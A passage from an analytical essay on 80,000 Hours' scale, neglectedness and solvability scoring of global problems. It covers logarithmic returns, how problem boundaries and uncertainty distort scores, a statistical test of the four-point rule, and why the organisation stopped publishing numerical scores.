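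80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm and are most likely logarithmic. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect this in a field with many separate problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If people solve the easiest problems first, they get about the same total benefit from each tenfold range of difficulty, but each range takes ten times the resources of the one before. Each tenfold increase in total resources therefore adds about as much benefit as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling adds about as much as the previous doubling.

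The pattern also holds roughly if people choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost, or if they know nothing and work on all of them at once. In one simulation of the second case, Cotton-Barratt used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of extra work fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

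He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest. That exclusion could apply to AI safety if a single breakthrough would solve most of the problem. Neglectedness scores are also highest at the beginning of a field, so the method gives its most favorable results where the approximation is least reliable.

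The three factors are harder to score separately when only a complete solution does any good. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so "good done per percentage of the problem solved" has no obvious meaning until the vaccine is finished. 80,000 Hours addresses this by counting a 10% chance of a complete solution as 10% of the problem solved. If nobody knows how difficult the problem is, each doubling of resources may well add a similar chance of success, in which case the logarithmic model still works.

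It fails when people do know roughly what a solution costs. When Covid-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference to the chance of vaccinating billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large one. If a project needs $100 million and has stalled at $90 million, the last $10 million is extremely valuable, even though the budget makes the project look 90 times more crowded than it did at $1 million.

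In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder suggest a different split that does not depend on diminishing returns. They define tractability as the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem. They replace neglectedness with leverage, the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average.

Suppose a problem takes $1 billion to solve, so that each million dollars solves 0.1% of it on average. If the next million would solve 0.5%, leverage is 5. With square-root returns, leverage would be 5 after the first $10 million and would fall to 0.5 by the end. With linear returns, it would always be 1, and newcomers would indeed achieve as much as the average worker. High leverage means that the next step is unusually productive, not necessarily that few people are working on the problem.

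Leverage is the better concept but harder to measure. Scorers can count the people working on AI safety today, but nobody knows how much work the whole problem requires. According to the *ITN framework* entry, the older factors are still appropriate where returns diminish, especially if they diminish logarithmically.

### How the boundaries of a problem affect its score

If returns are logarithmic, solvability should arguably vary by a factor of only about 100 between problems worth considering. Suppose a baseline problem has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times its current resources, for the same chance. Most problems that people can solve at all should be more solvable than that. A problem ten times more solvable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling, and such opportunities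 are rare among large, neglected problems.

Wiblin's 1% for AI risk is at the bottom of this range. The argument does not cover problems that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to approach, and teleportation is an example of both. Assuming that a speculative problem's solvability must be near the baseline therefore presupposes what the score is meant to measure.

This becomes a serious error when someone enlarges a problem to include parts that nobody can affect. Suppose a problem scores 10 for scale and 6 for solvability. Adding hopeless sub-problems worth 1,000 times as much raises scale to 16, but a doubling of effort still solves the same small part, so solvability should fall from 6 to 0. A scorer who believes solvability never varies by more than a factor of 100 would lower it by four points at most. The problem would then look at least ten times more pressing, although the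 extra money would pay for the same work. Someone scoring preparation for very advanced AI could easily make this mistake if they counted the ideal use of resources throughout the galaxy as part of "success".

Narrowing a problem can mislead as well. Suppose 1 million poor people are all equally cheap to help and receive $100 million a year in aid. A village of 1,000 of them that receives its proportional share, $100,000, scores six points lower on scale than the whole group and six points higher on neglectedness, so its total is the same, as it should be. But a village that receives nothing would look infinitely neglected if we compared only scale and resources, even though a dollar does no more good there than elsewhere.

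Such examples show that it is easy to define a field in which nobody works, but they do not rule out comparisons between natural categories, such as malaria and diabetes. Crowded fields can also contain good opportunities that almost nobody is pursuing. In 2017, only about four of the 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list appeared to focus on factory farming. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) argues that ranking problems does little good unless people also rank the solutions.

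A scorer can sometimes reject a whole problem without looking at particular solutions, because every solution is infeasible, other people will solve the problem anyway, or the problem is too small to matter. Otherwise the solvability score depends on the best solutions the scorer knows. If the scorer has missed a good one, the problem gets a low score, which discourages other people from looking for that solution.

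## How precise the scores are

Even a careful scorer gets some inputs wrong, and the sum of three uncertain scores is more uncertain than any one of them. 80,000 Hours told readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt". As a rule of thumb, it was reasonably confident that one problem was more effective to work on than another if its total was at least four points higher. It saw a gap of three points or less as a close call.

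### Testing the four-point rule

80,000 Hours did not derive this threshold, but it is easy to test under simple assumptions. Suppose the errors in all the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of one point per factor. Each score is then within a factor of 3.2 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The gap between two problems' total scores combines six such errors, three for each problem, so its standard error is √6, or about 2.4 points. If the standard error is two points per factor, the gap's standard error is about 4.9 points.

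| Gap between two totals | Chance the order is right, 1-point errors | Chance the order is right, 2-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 66% | 58% |
| 3 points | 89% | 73% |
| 4 points | 95% | 79% |
| 6 points | 99% | 89% |

The rule is reasonable if the errors are around one point and rather generous if they are around two. There is no sharp change in significance between a gap of three points and a gap of four. With either size of error, the one-point gap between health in poor countries and climate change meant very little.

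For AI, an error of two points is probably more realistic for scale and solvability. Wiblin's range of 1 to 10% for the risk spans two points of scale, without counting any doubt about how to compare extinction with ill health, and his solvability score was a guess. If AI's scores for scale and solvability each had an error of two points, health's each had an error of one, and the budgets were known exactly, the gap between the two problems' total scores would have an error of 3.2 points. AI's six-point lead would then be in the right direction about 97% of the time.

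Shared errors can make comparisons more or less reliable than these figures imply. If 80,000 Hours valued the future too highly, it overrated AI and engineered pandemics by the same amount, so their order would stay the same, but AI's lead over health might not hold. Errors within a single problem can also point the same way, for example if an enthusiast overrates it on every factor. If one-point errors in the three factors always move together, the error in the gap between two problems rises to 4.2 points and confidence in a four-point lead falls from 95% to 83%.

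Prior beliefs matter even more. The table assumes that, before scoring, all gaps were equally plausible. Someone might instead start out thinking that about two-thirds of pairs of problems differ by less than a factor of 10 (a standard deviation of two points, centred on zero). With one-point errors, this person should shrink a measured gap of 4 points to 1.6, a factor of about 6, and be 85% confident that the two problems are in the right order. With two-point errors, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points and the confidence to 62%. 80,000 Hours recommends this kind of reasoning when judging solutions. It starts by assuming that a solution is not very effective and moves away from that only as far as the evidence warrants.

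### What a single score can hide

A logarithmic score can look moderate even when the uncertainty behind it is enormous. Suppose doubling the effort is equally likely to solve 10% of a problem or only 0.01%. These outcomes score 6 and 0 for solvability. The method requires an expected value, so the two percentages should be averaged, which gives about 5% and a score of 5.4. Averaging the scores instead is an easy mistake, and the resulting score of 3 understates the expected solvability by a factor of about 16.

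The correct score of 5.4 is also the score of a programme that is certain to solve 5% of the problem. A reader who sees only the score can't tell the safe programme from the gamble, which gets nearly all of its value from the favourable case.

Averaging the percentages also favors problems the scorer knows less about. If the middle guess stays the same but the range around it widens, the expected value rises, because the high possibilities add more than the low ones take away. Under the normal model, one-point errors in all three factors raise the expected total 1.7 points above the total of the middle guesses, and two-point errors raise it by 6.9. Two problems with identical middle guesses could therefore end up more than five points apart because the scorer knew less about one of them. The real effect would be smaller, since nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem, but it could still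 be big enough to make the four-point rule unreliable. Anyone comparing totals needs to know whether the scorer wrote down middle guesses or expected values, and how wide the ranges were. This effect is in addition to the errors that arise when uncertain factors are correlated.

### Why 80,000 Hours discounts large differences

80,000 Hours doesn't believe the differences between problems are as large as its scores imply. Taken at face value, a gap of eight points between some problems means that work on one is 10,000 times as effective as work on the other. One reason it gives for doubting this is that a very high score may be a mistake nobody has noticed. Another is that the future is so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem may turn out to be useful.

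Even a high chance that the analysis is wrong can leave a large expected difference between two problems. Suppose one problem looks 10,000 times as good as another, but there is a 90% chance that the analysis is worthless and the two are equally good. The first is still about 1,000 times as good in expectation. A much lower estimate requires a prior belief that true differences of 10,000 times are rare.

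Unforeseen side benefits shrink the ratio much faster. Suppose that work on any problem has side benefits worth a thousandth of what work on the best problem achieves directly. The worst problem's value rises from 1 unit to 11, the best problem's barely changes, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 900. Even small side benefits therefore limit how much problems can differ in value.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, applied similar reasoning to charities. *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (Tomasik 2014) argues that indirect effects, the spread of ideas between fields, and the replaceability of donations narrow the differences between charities. If a donor fills a gap that someone else would have filled, that other person's money goes to another charity, so the gift partly works like a gift to that charity. Tomasik suspects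 that many charities differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and that charities within one field probably differ by a factor of less than 5. He also thinks some charities do net harm, which a logarithmic score cannot express because even the lowest score stands for a small amount of good.

Data on health programmes show larger differences than Tomasik expects within a field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the available studies in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), published on the organisation's site. He found that the best solutions are often many times better than the average one. The review opens with the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of about 100 health interventions in developing countries. The best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median.

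These ratios overstate the gain from choosing an intervention carefully. Someone who picks at random can expect the mean result, which is well above the median because a few interventions are excellent. 80,000 Hours' career guide says the best interventions are about 10 times as effective as the mean, which is much closer to Tomasik's factor of 5 than 10,000 is. The guide also notes that mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the top result.

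*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* supports the view that a few interventions far outperform the rest. It tests a later set of global health data against a Pareto distribution, a standard model for such lopsided data, and finds a good fit, though a log-normal distribution also fits well. This evidence concerns measured health benefits, so it doesn't address Tomasik's main point that unmeasured side effects narrow the gaps.

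Todd still thinks the choice of problem matters a great deal. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, he estimates that work on global health does about 100 times as much good as work on social issues in rich countries. He gets a factor of 20 from the difference in income between poor people in rich countries and those in poor countries, and a factor of 5 from choosing the best health programmes. As a rough check, health services in rich countries will pay over $1 million to save a life, more than 300 times what the best charities in poor countries need.

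There is no comparable check for the next step, from global health to existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* guesses that this step multiplies a person's impact by another 10 to 100. With a factor of 10 to 100 for the first step, the total could reach 10,000, but the article suggests acting as if the differences are more like 1,000-fold. 80,000 Hours' current problem list also stays below 10,000, claiming that work on the most pressing problems is 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

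80,000 Hours' considered view put a factor of 10 to 100 between existential risk and global health, which is worth two to four points. The published scores of 27 for AI and 21 for health were six points apart, a factor of 1,000, so the considered view implied a gap 10 to 100 times smaller. The four-point rule doesn't make this smaller gap a close call, because the rule was meant for raw scores and the smaller gap already includes a discount for error.

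### When personal fit outweighs the problem

The true size of the gap matters most to people who are much better suited to a lower-ranked problem. If the scores are exact, the four-point fit bonus cannot close AI's six-point lead over health. But if AI's total were two points too high and health's two points too low, the true scores would be 25 and 23, and someone with a fit score of 4 for health and 0 for AI would do ten times as much good in health as in AI.

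Errors this large are plausible. Under the table's assumptions, the true gap would be under four points about 21% of the time with one-point errors and 34% of the time with two-point errors. If the true gap is two to four points, as 80,000 Hours' later guess implies, the largest possible difference in fit is always at least as large.

80,000 Hours' advice to individuals was also more flexible than its scores. It once advised someone choosing between a senior job in international development policy and a junior one in emerging technology policy. The person seemed able to contribute about 100 times as much in the senior job and was also a better fit for it, so 80,000 Hours recommended development over AI. A factor of 100 is worth four points. If development scores about the same as health in poor countries, the published totals would have supported this advice only if the better fit had added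 more than another factor of 10. The advice is much easier to justify if the gap between the problems is smaller than the published one. 80,000 Hours also often steers biologists towards pandemics instead of AI.

Fit is hard to predict, and 80,000 Hours warns that people underestimate how skilled and enthusiastic they can become when they take up something new. A low fit score at the start of a career may reflect unfamiliarity more than a lack of ability. If a top problem might offer ten times the impact, 80,000 Hours thinks it is often worth spending some time testing one's fit before ruling the problem out.

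Because the ranking is uncertain, a community also has reason to spread its members across different problems, since people who work on a lower-ranked problem may discover that it should rank higher. 80,000 Hours suggests that perhaps 50% of its community should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary ones and 20% on thirty or more others.

### Why the published scores ended

On 20 December 2023, Vasco Grilo posted *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems and careers?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo (2023) asked how 80,000 Hours arrives at its rankings and pointed out that the answer affects many people's careers. In a 2022 survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others, 58% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

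Arden Koehler, then 80,000 Hours' website director, replied that the organisation had moved away from numerical scores for two reasons. Staff did not think the rough calculations behind the numbers were driving their views, and the numbers gave "a misleading sense of precision". Ranges could have fixed the problem of precision, for example by giving AI's total as 27, give or take three points. But even with ranges, a reader who refuted the calculation would not have changed the staff's views if they held those views for other reasons.

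The scores never settled the ranking alone, because 80,000 Hours also weighed other evidence. It now combines the evidence entirely by judgement. Koehler, the "point person" for the list, surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues, and then decided the final order without a vote or formula. Her role became formal only in 2023, when 80,000 Hours had two research staff. She often changed the order in response to surveys, feedback or events without first redoing the underlying research.

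Outsiders can check less under this system because 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. When it published scores, a reader could dispute climate change's neglectedness score, for example, and work out the effect on its total. 80,000 Hours had listed this as an advantage of numbers, since a clear analysis makes it easier for others to criticise the reasoning. The problem profiles still explain why each problem matters, but they don't show how one person weighed those reasons against each other.

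Grilo suggested combining the advisers' rankings with a formula, as forecasting groups do, or scoring whichever factors drive the staff's views. Koehler was unsure whether another scoring model would be worth the time and expected that it would also look too precise. She said that scale, neglectedness and solvability still substantially drive the organisation's views. She also agreed with part of Thorstad's criticism, that reducing existential risk is probably not astronomically valuable and so cannot override every other consideration.

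Another reader asked whether 80,000 Hours chose its advisers for their expertise or because they shared its values. Koehler said that the ideal was often both, and that credible experts with time to help were harder to find than people with the right values. This is a weakness because, if the advisers share assumptions about future generations or AI, surveying more of them will not average out the resulting errors.

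The process had changed little by August 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* still describes a point person who gathers views and a website director who makes the final editorial decisions, and it still gives no formula for combining the views. In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours said it surveyed experts and advisers "regularly" about its most central views. The current version mentions the surveys but not their frequency.

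In 2023, 80,000 Hours ranked only its top five problems and left the rest unordered in several groups. In June 2025, it replaced these categories with a more unified list, running from its top priorities to less pressing issues. An ordered list avoids false precision, but it hides the size of the gaps, so readers can no longer tell a close call from a hundredfold difference. It also hides uncertainty about the order. When 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, it said that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, or might turn out to be much less pressing than it thought.

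80,000 Hours writes on its current list that it is "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong in at least some ways. In *Research process and principles*, it also acknowledges that most of its outside advisers share its basic worldview. If that worldview is deeply mistaken, 80,000 Hours expects that it would struggle to find out and correct its course.
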